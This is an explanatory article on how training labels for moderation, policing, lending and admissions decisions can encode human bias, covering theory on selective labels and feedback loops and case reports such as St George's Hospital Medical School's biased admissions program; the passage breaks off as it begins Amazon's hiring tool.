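# Training labels for moral and legal judgements: recorded human decisions and idealised judgements

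## What a label for a judgement records

A training label is the answer attached to an example that a computer program learns from. A photograph might be labelled "cat" and a job application "hire". Companies, courts and government agencies use such programs to make or support judgements about people, such as which posts to take off a website, which defendants to release before trial and which applicants should get a loan. The labels come from people. Some are decisions that people made in their ordinary work, perhaps years before anyone thought of training a program on them. Others come from people's answers to factual questions, which a developer turned into verdicts with a rule. Others are verdicts that people gave because a researcher asked for them. The same case can get a different label from each source, and programs trained on different sources will then judge differently.

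### How a model learns from labels

The usual method is supervised learning. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, describes the result as a function that takes in the features of an example (the words of a post, say) and returns one label from a fixed set, such as 0 for "keep" and 1 for "remove". Training gradually adjusts numbers in this function, or model, until its predictions come close to the labels in the data. Training never compares the labels with anything outside the dataset.

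A large enough model could memorise its examples, so developers hold some of them back as a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Accuracy is the share of held-back examples on which the model's prediction matches the label, whether or not the label is correct. If the same people labelled the training and test examples under the same conditions, accuracy measures how well the model predicts the labels those people give.

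### One post, four labels

In an invented case, two members of a local forum have fallen out over a building project, and one of them writes, "Come to Thursday's meeting and see what happens to you." The forum forbids threats of violence. Does the post break the rule?

Suppose a moderator removed the post and the forum's software logged the removal. That log entry is a **recorded decision**. The moderator was answering a practical question, whether to keep or remove the post, and may have seen it without the surrounding thread or known its author from earlier trouble. On a big commercial platform, they would also have been in a hurry. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds, and often start with whatever takes least time. According to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost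 of content moderation and data labelling*, workers in Colombia and Kenya described 7 to 12 seconds per case, with pay cuts as a form of discipline and bonuses that can make up 70% of income. A Colombian moderator in UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* complained of a quality standard that changes every month. Much of this is workers' testimony, some of it from a trade union's campaign. It is better evidence that moderators are under pressure than of how many decisions the pressure changes, and the Indian study's researchers, writing in The Conversation (2025), said there was little data on the second point. Still, a moderator who expects a penalty for leaving up a threat, but none for deleting a joke, has a good reason to delete.

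The log also doesn't show how much judgement the moderator used. According to *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a content-labelling model, large platforms mostly forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion and write their policies as black-and-white codes. On Reddit, each community adds its own rules to the site's, and *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) describes moderators there who settle grey areas by context, precedent and unwritten custom. So "removed" can mean that the moderator followed a code they thought silly, or that they applied their own reading of a vague rule. The label also depends on the policy in force at the time. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image filters, is based on the fact that a small clause can reverse the right answer for the same picture. If the forum stopped removing veiled threats in June, a label from May that marks one as "removed"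 is out of date, even though nobody made a mistake.

For a **factual label**, the developer asks narrower questions, such as whether the post mentions physical harm and whether it addresses a particular person, then applies a rule that a post with both features is a violation. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues collected such labels, which they call descriptive, by asking paid online participants whether each of three features was present. A "yes" to any one of them counted as a violation. The participants never saw this rule and did not know that a verdict would follow, so as far as they could tell, their answers affected nobody's interests. Our post names no harm, so a literal-minded annotator answers "no" to the question about physical harm, and the label does not record the menace. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of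 the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes a real case of the same failure, in which an assessor using an automated system for allocating home carers recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

An **elicited verdict** comes from showing someone the rule and the post and asking whether the post breaks the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues call the result a normative label. The annotator now knows the rule and knows that "yes" means finding fault with somebody, but has no queue to clear, no bonus tied to the forum's targets and no angry author to face afterwards. Even without these pressures, people in the researchers' experiment found fewer violations when asked for a verdict than the factual answers implied. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict may hurt someone, whereas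 a factual slip only misdescribes the world. The experiment compared factual labels with elicited verdicts but included no decisions made at work, so it can't show how a moderator's log would differ from either.

The last kind is an **idealised judgement**, the verdict people would give if they could see the whole thread, had enough time, and had no stake in the quarrel or dislike of the author. Philosophers have described ideal judges of this kind. No database records such verdicts, so developers can only approximate them. Balagopalan and colleagues propose gathering verdicts in "idealized settings that manage or mitigate bias", and concede that this costs much more than reusing old decisions. Somebody must also decide which conditions are ideal, including whether the judge should know that the author has threatened people before, since this is relevant to what the words meant but can also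 prejudice the judge.

### How a label can be wrong

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write *Y\** for what a decision-maker wants to know and *Y* for the label that stands in for it in the data. *Y\** is typically something nobody observes directly, such as the "toxicity" of a comment. The two can differ because of random error, because of systematic error, or because *Y* measures something else.

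Random errors, such as misplaced clicks, don't depend on who wrote the post or what it says, and collecting labels from several annotators reduces their effect. If each annotator independently mislabels one post in ten, a majority vote of five is wrong on fewer than one in a hundred.

Systematic error leans one way for some kinds of case. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, give a small example in the form of a program. Everyone who can repay a loan gets one, except that bias causes the refusal of 10% of those who can repay but live in a poor neighbourhood. Mary, who lives there, has a 0.9 chance of her loan. John, who lives elsewhere and is no better a risk, has a chance of 1. In general the mechanism is the set of probabilities

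P(recorded label | right label, group),

which for two groups and a yes-or-no label comes to four numbers: for each group, the chance that a deserved "yes" turns into "no" and the chance that a deserved "no" turns into "yes". Purely random error would make the chance of a flip the same for both groups, and a second version of the program adds noise of that kind separately. Majority voting does not help Mary. Five loan officers with the same prejudice will outvote the truth about as reliably as one of them will miss it.

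A label can also accurately record something other than what developers want to predict. A measurable stand-in like this is called a proxy label, and arrest is the standard example. Developers predict arrests because police and courts have records of arrests, not of offences, but many crimes never come to light, and officers choose whom to arrest for those that do. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that used past health-care costs to predict patients' need for care. It underestimated how ill Black patients were, because the health system had historically given them too few resources. The cost records could all have been accurate, and Alderman and colleagues point out that error-free measurement would not keep social inequalities out of the data.

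In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a label contains a systematic error or answers a different question, and Guerdan and colleagues call both "target variable bias". The distinction still matters because the two problems need different remedies. Better training might correct a moderator who reads one dialect as aggressive, but it can't turn a label for "mentions physical harm" into a label for "breaks the rule against threats".

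### Why a high test score can hide the fault

Random labelling error tends to be noticeable because no model can predict a misplaced click, so scores stay below 100%. It can still mislead when two models have similar scores. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* reports that on corrected labels for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a smaller image-recognition network outperforms a larger one once the share of originally mislabelled test pictures rises by 5%.

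Systematic error is different because it forms a pattern that a model can learn. Suppose moderators judged 1,000 held-back forum posts correctly, except for 30 harmless ones that they removed because they misread the dialect. A model that has learned to make the same mistake scores 100%, while a model that applies the rule correctly to every post scores 97%, so a developer who goes by the score rejects the correct model. The same thing happens when the labels record answers to the wrong question, because the test labels do too. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) makes this point about hiring, where models that learn from tainted decisions look good under standard evaluation.

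Checking this on real data requires a dataset with two sets of labels, which is rare. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used one that records people's guesses about how 856 school pupils would do, along with how the pupils actually did. The researchers trained models on the guesses, applied several methods for making predictions fairer, and scored the results against both sets of labels. Making models fairer seemed to reduce accuracy when they were scored against the guesses. Fairer models were more accurate when scored against the real outcomes, and the methods that had looked best on the guesses did worse. Only the test labels differed between the two scorings, so they account for the reversal, though this is a single small dataset and the paper calls the outcomes only "less biased".

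Audits for discrimination can have the same problem. A common check compares false positive rates between groups, which in our case means the share of each group's innocent posts that the model removes. Calculating these rates requires knowing which posts were innocent, and auditors usually rely on the same labels for that. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that researchers writing about such checks often admit the labels might be biased but rarely measure whether they are.

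### What would make a label correct

We can check a prediction of school results by waiting for the results, but no later event shows whether the forum post broke the rule against threats. If its author later hits someone, we learn that the author was dangerous, but an idle threat may break the rule just as much. The textbook chapter argues that human judgement is unavoidable where no objective ground truth exists, because people must first decide what counts as an instance of the target.

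Adding more annotators does not solve the problem either. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people chose the better of two conflicting moderation decisions under the policy of the social network Bluesky. Their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) argues that much disagreement of this kind is legitimate and that a majority vote hides it. Polling a million people about our post would show precisely what share of them sees a threat, but it would not settle whether the forum should follow the majority, its own moderators or the letter of its rule.

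*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta says its newer AI moderation makes 13% fewer mistakes than humans do, while employees say the systems miss nuance and take down posts that should stay. Both claims could be true, because an error rate depends on whose verdicts the test treats as correct.

People who build and study these systems give two main answers to the question of what makes a label correct. One is fidelity to the institution, which means that the correct label is the one its decision-makers would give. Balagopalan and colleagues lean towards this view when they say that such systems aim to automate human judgements, and that the verdict elicited from people is therefore arguably the right output. There is a decent case for this view, since experienced moderators know things the rulebook omits, and members can reasonably expect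 to be treated as others were last week. The obvious drawback is that a system trained on a prejudiced institution's decisions will reproduce its prejudice.

The other answer is fidelity to the rule, or to the value the rule should serve. O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, used a second language model to check whether the written rules could support each of more than 193,000 decisions by a moderation model. In one sample, weighted towards contested cases, the moderation model had left up 6,760 posts that moderators had removed. An ordinary test would count all of these as errors, but the checker judged that the rules could support leaving up 5,449 of them. In about 6% of cases, the model and the moderator agreed on a decision that the rules did not support. The exact proportions are somewhat uncertain, because the checker is itself a model and was compared with human raters on only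 30 cases. The larger difficulty is that a rule can support more than one answer. For removals on r/AskReddit, the checker could justify the opposite decision 32% of the time when given only the rules' headings, and 10% of the time when given the full text.

Fidelity to a value is a broader test than fidelity to a rule, because it can show that the rule itself is wrong. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) measures automated moderation against free expression and recognised human rights standards. A platform could enforce its own code flawlessly and still fall short of them. The usual account of the health-care algorithm treats cost as a poor proxy for need, but the textbook chapter raises the possibility that the health-care system wanted to cut costs, regardless of whose health would benefit. If so, cost was the right label for the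 system's purpose, and the objection should be to that purpose rather than to the label.

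## Theory: what a model learns from biased decisions

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows mathematically that whether a model trained on prejudiced decisions repeats the prejudice depends on the training label. The title refers to "bias in, bias out", a common saying in machine learning that such a model will repeat the prejudice. The records of one prejudiced police force can produce a program that is harsher on the group the officers disliked or one that is more lenient towards it, depending on what developers take from the records as the label.

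### A prejudiced search

Rambachan and Roth's example is a police officer deciding whether to search a pedestrian. They describe each pedestrian with four variables:

- X is what the police record, such as age, sex, time and place.
- U is what the officer notices but nobody records, such as nervous behaviour.
- R is the group, with R = 1 for African Americans and R = 0 for white people.
- Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 if the person is carrying contraband and Y = 0 if not.

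The officer gains 1 from finding contraband and pays a cost c for every search. A prejudiced officer also gets an extra payoff τ (tau) from searching an African American. If E[Y|X,U,R] is the chance of contraband given everything the officer knows, a search is worthwhile to the officer when

E[Y|X,U,R] ≥ c − τR.

The officer therefore applies a search threshold of c to white pedestrians and a lower threshold of c − τ to African Americans. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The officer judges the risk correctly but requires less of it to search African Americans.

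The problem of **selective labels** arises when outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. Officers find out what people have in their pockets only if they search them, banks see repayment only from people who got a loan, and courts see whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge released them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve.

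### One police force, three labels

An invented example illustrates the results. Suppose that some pedestrians have the same recorded details, say young men stopped late at night on the same street, and that both groups carry contraband equally often. A third of the pedestrians look calm, and 2% of these carry contraband. The rate is 10% for the third who look uneasy and 30% for the third who look furtive, so the true average is 14%. The cost c is 0.20.

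Unprejudiced officers search only the furtive people and find contraband on 30% of them. Demeanour isn't recorded, so a model trained on the results of those searches predicts 30% for everyone with these recorded features, more than twice the true figure. If the officers are prejudiced, with τ = 0.12, the threshold for searching African Americans drops to 8%, so the officers search the uneasy ones too and their success rate falls to 20%. At τ = 0.20 they search every African American and find contraband on 14%.

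| Prejudice (τ) | African Americans searched | Prediction if the label is the outcome, searched people only | Prediction if the label is the decision to search | Prediction if the label is the outcome, with unsearched people scored as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Furtive | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 0.12 | Uneasy and furtive | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| 0.20 | Everyone | 14% | 100% | 14% |

The predictions for white pedestrians stay at the values in the top row throughout.

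Rambachan and Roth's Theorem 1 covers the model trained on search outcomes. Let U\* be how much riskier a person seems to the officer than others with the same record. The model's prediction is then

E[Y|X,R] + E[U\* | X, R, U\* ≥ c − τR − E[Y|X,R]],

which is the true average plus the average extra risk among the people who cleared the bar. More prejudice means a lower bar for African Americans, so the people searched are less unusual and the extra term shrinks. A program that searches anyone above a fixed predicted risk will therefore search fewer African Americans the more prejudiced the officers were. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The theorem concerns the direction of change, so it doesn't guarantee that African Americans come out ahead of white people, who may have a different average risk to begin with.

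Theorem 2 covers a model trained to predict the decision itself. More prejudice leads to more searches of African Americans, so the model predicts higher search rates for them and inherits the bias. Rambachan and Roth cite several papers reporting that developers of hiring software commonly use the human decision as the label.

A model can also inherit bias from a seemingly minor choice about how to label people who were not searched. If developers record them all as having no contraband, each extra search can change a zero to a one, so the group that officers search most looks riskiest (Theorem 3). Some medical prediction models are also trained on data that count untested patients as healthy. In the bottom row of the table, both models trained on outcomes estimate the risk for African Americans exactly right but get the risk for white people wrong, with one estimating it at 30% and the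 other at 10%.

Reversal requires an outcome that someone can check, such as what a search found. A log of forum removals contains only decisions, so Theorem 2 is the relevant result for a moderation model trained on such a log.

The results carry over to hiring, where prejudice produces fewer labels for the disfavoured group instead of more. A manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants hires only exceptional ones. A model trained on employees' later performance then overestimates Black applicants in general and recommends hiring more of them. By the same reasoning, a manager who lowers the bar to help a group can leave records that lead a model to underestimate that group. Reversing the bias isn't necessarily good for the employer, since it rests on a prediction error. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares the two kinds of model and finds that the one that reverses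 bias is better for the firm when prejudice is mild, while the one that inherits it is better when prejudice is stronger.

Rambachan and Roth also ran a simulation on data from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, covering over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They kept only the stops that led to a search, and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the unrecorded information U. They used one part of the data to estimate how likely each person was to be carrying contraband. In the other part, they treated people whose estimated likelihood fell below a cut-off as if officers had let them go without a search. They imitated prejudice by lowering the cut-off for African Americans. They always kept half of the searches, but African Americans' share of these rose from 80% to 95% as their cut-off fell.

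As the simulated prejudice increased, fewer African Americans fell in the riskier half of the predictions when the label was the outcome of a search, but more did when the label was the decision or when cancelled searches counted as zeros. So the theorems' predictions held with real features and limited data. The simulation provides little evidence about how New York's officers behaved, because the researchers added the prejudice themselves in the form their theory assumes.

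### Audits with missing outcomes

Selective labels also make it harder to check whether a model is fair. Suppose a bank wants applicants who would repay to have the same chance of a loan in two groups. It only knows who repaid among the people it lent to, so if it runs the check on them, it will find a 100% approval rate in both groups, however it treats applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this and shows that for two other common fairness measures, equality among accepted people doesn't guarantee equality in the whole population.

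A bank might try to fill the gaps by predicting whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. The error in its estimate of a group's share of good payers then equals the share of the group it rejected multiplied by the average prediction error among those rejected. Suppose the bank rejects half of group B and underestimates the repayment rate of that half by 20 percentage points. Group B will look 10 points less creditworthy than it is. If it was 10 points more creditworthy than group A, and the figure for group A is accurate, the two groups will look the same. The bank can't measure the error directly because it never lent to the rejected applicants.

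### How a threshold enlarges a bias

A model that inherits bias may repeat it, but it can also amplify it. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) consider an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B. Each group has a best classifier, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes given the recorded features. This classifier is still wrong about a fraction η (eta) of people, because the features leave some uncertainty. Under what they call labelling bias, each member of group B who merits acceptance has a probability ν (nu) of getting a negative label. All other labels are correct.

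If the best classifier would accept 100 people from group B and η is 0.2, then 80 of them truly merit acceptance. Suppose prejudiced labellers mark 40% of those 80 as negative, which leaves 48 positive labels and 52 negative ones. Because most of the labels are negative, the classifier that best fits them rejects all 100 people. It wrongly rejects 80 people, compared with the 32 the labellers wrongly rejected.

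If the labellers instead mislabel 30% of the deserving, 56 positive labels remain and the model accepts everyone, including the 24 deserving people whom the labellers turned away. In this case the model removes the bias. The model's decision changes at (1 − η)(1 − ν) = ½, which for η = 0.2 means mislabelling 37.5% of the deserving. When the features are less informative, less prejudice is enough to change the decision. For η = 0.4, the threshold is about 17%.

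A test that uses the same labels would favour the wrong classifier, as with the misread dialect on the forum. When 40% are mislabelled, a classifier that rejects all 100 people matches 52 of the recorded labels, while one that accepts them all matches 48.

A model that outputs probabilities has no such tipping point. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that labelling bias multiplies the probability for each member of group B by 1 − ν. A true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.48 when labellers mislabel 40% of the deserving members of group B, and 0.56 when they mislabel 30%. The model reproduces the bias at its original size and still ranks the members of group B correctly relative to one another. But someone usually has to act on the probabilities, and a cut-off at 0.5 brings back the all-or-nothing result. If a bank ranks both groups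 in one list, a group B applicant with a true probability of 0.8 and a score of 0.48 will come below a group A applicant with a true probability of 0.5.

Thresholds can exaggerate a pattern even when every label is correct. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female health workers. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. The most accurate classifier labels them all nurses. A model that picks labels at random in proportion to its probabilities would label about two-thirds of them nurses, but it would make more mistakes, and few people would want a court or a bank to decide their case at random.

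The same arithmetic applies when a model guesses people's race rather than judging their conduct. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) examines a commercial file of American voters. The vendor estimates the probability that a voter belongs to each racial or ethnic group, then assigns the most likely one. In North Carolina, where many voters state their race when they register, the file had 28.2% fewer African Americans than the voters' own answers showed. Dong and colleagues attribute 16.3 points of the shortfall to inaccurate probabilities and 11.9 points to choosing the most likely group. That method also lowered the count of voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states, compared with adding up the probabilities. In Hawaii, where the largest group is Asian, it overcounted Asian voters.

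The size of the effect depends on how well the features separate the classes. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) notes that when the features separate the classes poorly, the best possible classifier can give nearly everyone the same label even if that label is only slightly more common. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found in controlled experiments that amplification occurred mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the class the model was supposed to predict. Training can contribute too. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard training can settle on a predictor that fits the majority and neglects features that matter for the minority, and derives a minimum amount of further training needed to correct this.

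### When decisions become the next labels

The model discussed so far is trained once, on a fixed set of human decisions. In practice, developers often retrain a model on new data, and its earlier decisions affect what those data contain. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this feedback in software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols.

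Their model has one officer and two areas. An urn represents the crime records, with a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The officer has no prejudice and finds crime at its true rate.

When the two areas have equal crime rates, the proportion of red balls settles at a random value rather than converging to one half. The distribution of that value depends only on the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split between the areas is equally likely in the long run.

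When the rates differ even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. Suppose crime rates are 10% in area A and 11% in area B. If the urn is half black, about 52% of the new balls will be black. If it is 90% black, about 91% of them will be. The black share is always slightly higher among the new balls than in the urn, so the urn's black share keeps growing, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually patrols only area B. The model correctly ranks B above A for crime but greatly overestimates the difference.

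They also simulated the urn with drug-crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. Of two neighbourhoods, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation sent all of them there. Reports from residents reduce the problem because they enter the records wherever the patrols are. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the researchers' formula gives the busier neighbourhood about 60% of patrols in the long run. This assumes that people report crime at its true rate everywhere, and the researchers cite considerable evidence that they don't.

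Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit an area. If patrols spend 90% of their days in one place, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there. In the simulations, this brought the urn back to the correct shares.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs another case of runaway feedback, which amounts to a bank choosing among applicants who would all repay. One feature splits the applicants into groups of 10% and 90%, and the only thing that can be adjusted in the bank's simple model is the weight on that feature. The right weight is zero, which means lending to everyone. If the bank starts with any positive weight, it lends only to the 10%, sees that they all repay and concludes that the feature is an excellent sign. Retraining then pushes the weight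 to its maximum, even though no applicant has changed their behaviour and every label the bank collected is correct.

In the loop that Taori and Hashimoto study, by contrast, the model's outputs directly become labels. For example, people let software tag their photographs, and a developer later collects the tagged photographs to train the next version. Suppose each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, and one round of training shifts the bias by at most δ. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total shift never exceeds δ(m + k)/m, however many rounds there are. With nine machine labels for every human one, the limit is ten times δ. Fresh human labels therefore keep the bias from growing without limit, although they don't remove any prejudice of the people who supply them.

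*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using the city's crime records. It compared PredPol, a commercial prediction method, with the simpler practice of sending officers to recent crime hot spots. PredPol was the most accurate method in 87.5% of the scenarios. It also had the smallest racial gap in patrols relative to crime in 75% of the scenarios, but its racial gap widened over time in 75% of them, so this advantage might not last.

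The direction of the bias depended on the crimes in the data. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used records of all crimes. When patrols started out concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and then drifted towards the other's, the racial gap shrank for a while. The urn can do this once, if it starts with more balls for the area with less crime. Semsar and colleagues suggest that in a real city, where crime patterns shift with the seasons and police policy, the gap might shrink and grow repeatedly.

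There is little evidence from deployment. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial, published in 2018, that compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. It found no significant racial difference in arrests. The trial did not examine where patrols would end up after long use, which the feedback models address.

### Where the assumptions matter

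Blum and Stangl assume that the model has access to group membership, either because the data include it or because other features reveal it. If the model in their example could not distinguish the groups, and group B made up a fifth of the applicants in question, about 74% of the labels would be positive and the model would instead accept everyone. This fits Hall and colleagues' finding that amplification is mostly a problem when group membership is easy to recognise. Membership can often be recognised at least roughly. In the voter file, for example, race is inferred from details such as names and addresses, with the errors that Dong and colleagues measured.

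Rambachan and Roth's results still hold when race is removed from the data if other features reveal it perfectly. If they reveal it imperfectly, greater prejudice against African Americans can mostly lower the predicted risk of white people instead. For example, suppose most white people and few African Americans share some feature. As officers become more prejudiced, they might start searching low-risk African Americans who have it. The results of those searches would lower the predicted risk of everyone with the feature, most of whom are white.

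The results also depend on the form of the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth assume that officers assess risk accurately but apply a lower threshold to one group. The theorems still hold if officers make random errors of a fairly general kind, but the researchers acknowledge that stereotypes, or less accurate judgements about one group, might lead to different conclusions. They also assume that outcomes are recorded honestly. If an officer plants evidence on African Americans, or overlooks it on white people, the recorded outcome Y is wrong and Theorem 1 no longer applies.

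Blum and Stangl assume that labellers are equally likely to wrongly reject any deserving member of group B. Real prejudice may mostly affect borderline cases, where it is easier to excuse. Strong candidates from group B would then keep their positive labels, and a model with enough detail about them could still accept them while rejecting the rest of the group.

The proofs also assume unlimited data. With only 100 labels, 48% of them positive on average, positives would be in the majority by chance about three times in ten, and the model would then accept everyone. With 10,000 labels this would almost never happen. Collecting more labels from the same prejudiced people therefore makes the amplification more likely.

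A method that works in theory can also need a lot of data. Blum and Stangl prove that a fairness constraint can recover the best classifier under certain conditions, and *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) tested this on simulated data in which deserving members of the minority were missing. After training on 300 examples, a model with only seven parameters agreed with the best classifier on 84% of test cases on average, and it took 30,000 examples to reach 98%. When the two groups differed in how many people merited acceptance, the method failed to recover the best classifier even with 30,000 examples.

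### What the records leave open

Rambachan and Roth's theorem shows that biased decisions need not produce a model with the same bias, because it provides a counterexample to the general claim that they do. Developers can't use the theorem to predict which way their own model will be biased, since that depends on facts missing from their data.

The invented pedestrians show how large the gap can be. Officers searched a third of the white people and found contraband on 30% of those searched, so at least 10% of the whole group carried contraband. If everyone who was not searched had some, the figure would be 77%. Assuming that officers searched the riskiest people first lowers the upper limit to 30%. The two models trained on outcomes predict the ends of this narrower range. The model that scores unsearched people as zero predicts 10%, and the model that treats them like the searched people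 predicts 30%. The true rate was 14%, but it can't be determined from the records.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar result for algorithms meant to improve on human decisions. When a judge may have seen information that the algorithm lacks, even a larger sample of the same kind gives only a range for how accurate and fair the algorithm could be, unless researchers add further assumptions.

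It would narrow with data on outcomes for people whom the decision-makers would normally have passed over. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Kilbertus and others that a system learning from selective labels must make some decisions at random to avoid making bias worse. A bank would have to lend to some people it expects to default, and the police would have to search some people they have no reason to suspect.

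## Case reports: systems trained on past decisions

The best-documented case of a program that inherited bias from recorded decisions dates from the 1970s. It closely fits Rambachan and Roth's inheritance theorem, because the program was designed only to reproduce what human selectors had decided. More recent cases are harder to interpret, because the public often doesn't know exactly what the label was, or the label mixes a decision with an outcome.

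### St George's: weights set by hand

St George's Hospital Medical School in London received around 2,000 applications a year in the 1970s and 1980s and interviewed about a quarter of the applicants. About 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so the first round, which assessors did on paper, mattered a great deal. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes how Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor, wrote a program to take over this round. He wanted to save time and hoped to make the process fairer by removing inconsistencies between assessors. The label was the selection panel's grading of each written application, which determined who got an interview.

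Accounts differ on how the program came to match the panel. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes it as machine learning, with old admission files as the training data that showed the computer which characteristics went with admission. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school, found instead that Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over several years and kept "adjusting the program accordingly" (quoted in Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*). He set the weights by hand rather than fitting them with an algorithm, and gave negative weights to being female and to being "non-Caucasian" to bring the program closer to the selectors' decisions. The commission's account is safer to rely on because the commission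 had examined the program.

The distinction matters less than it might seem, because Franglen did slowly, by hand, what training does automatically. But he had to decide to include race, which the program inferred from surname and place of birth because the application form didn't ask about it. A modern model given the surnames could learn the same pattern without anyone deciding to look for it.

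By 1979 the program closely matched the panel. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports a "90-95% correlation" with the panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum says that the program and the assessors both scored that year's applicants and agreed 90 to 95% of the time. Correlation and agreement are different statistics, because two sets of grades can correlate strongly and still put many people on opposite sides of a cut-off. The school took the result as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 the program handled all the initial selection.

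Neither statistic is much use for detecting prejudice. The editorial reports that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. If the number of interviews was fixed, 60 other people got those places, so removing the penalties would have changed at most 120 decisions, or 6%. The school already accepted about that much disagreement between the program and the panel. A program without the penalties might have matched the panel nearly as well.

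The same arithmetic weakens one of the editorial's arguments. Lowry and Macpherson cite the high correlation as evidence that the program was "not introducing new bias". Franglen needed the negative weights to imitate the panel, which is better evidence that the panel was biased. But this doesn't show that his penalties were the same size as the panel's, so the program could have somewhat enlarged or reduced the original bias.

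Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, described in a blog post more than thirty years later how staff discovered the bias. A junior administrator, William Evans, had raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. In November 1986 Collier walked past Evans's office while Evans was entering applications, saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen, and asked him to change the answers for one applicant. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. Franglen then came into the room and, when Collier told him that the program was illegal, replied, "It used to be worse."

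Collier's numbers fit the commission's. According to IEEE Spectrum, the commission found that a non-European name could lose an applicant 15 points and that women lost three points on average. These add up to 18, the difference Collier remembered seeing (on his account, a higher score was worse). Changing one applicant's sex and race while holding everything else fixed is a small experiment, but it was enough here because the program applied the same rules to everybody, and nobody could have run it as cleanly on the human panel.

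Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the commission, which published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, 1988). The commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school. The school tried to contact people who might have suffered and offered places to three applicants it had turned down. The commission also criticised the staff, many of whom did not know what the program contained, and recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin so that schools could monitor their own decisions.

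St George's may not have been the worst offender. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, although Lowry and Macpherson note that such figures mean little without knowing who applied. *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych*, from City St George's, recounts that in 1986 Burke and Collier had already published a paper on discrimination in London medical schools. Unlike the other schools, St George's had recorded its prejudice as numbers that an investigator could read.

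### Amazon: a penalty with more than one explanation

Amazon's CV-ranking tool is probably the most widely cited example of a model that learned prejudice from past hiring, but its training label isn't public. Almost everything known about the tool comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources.

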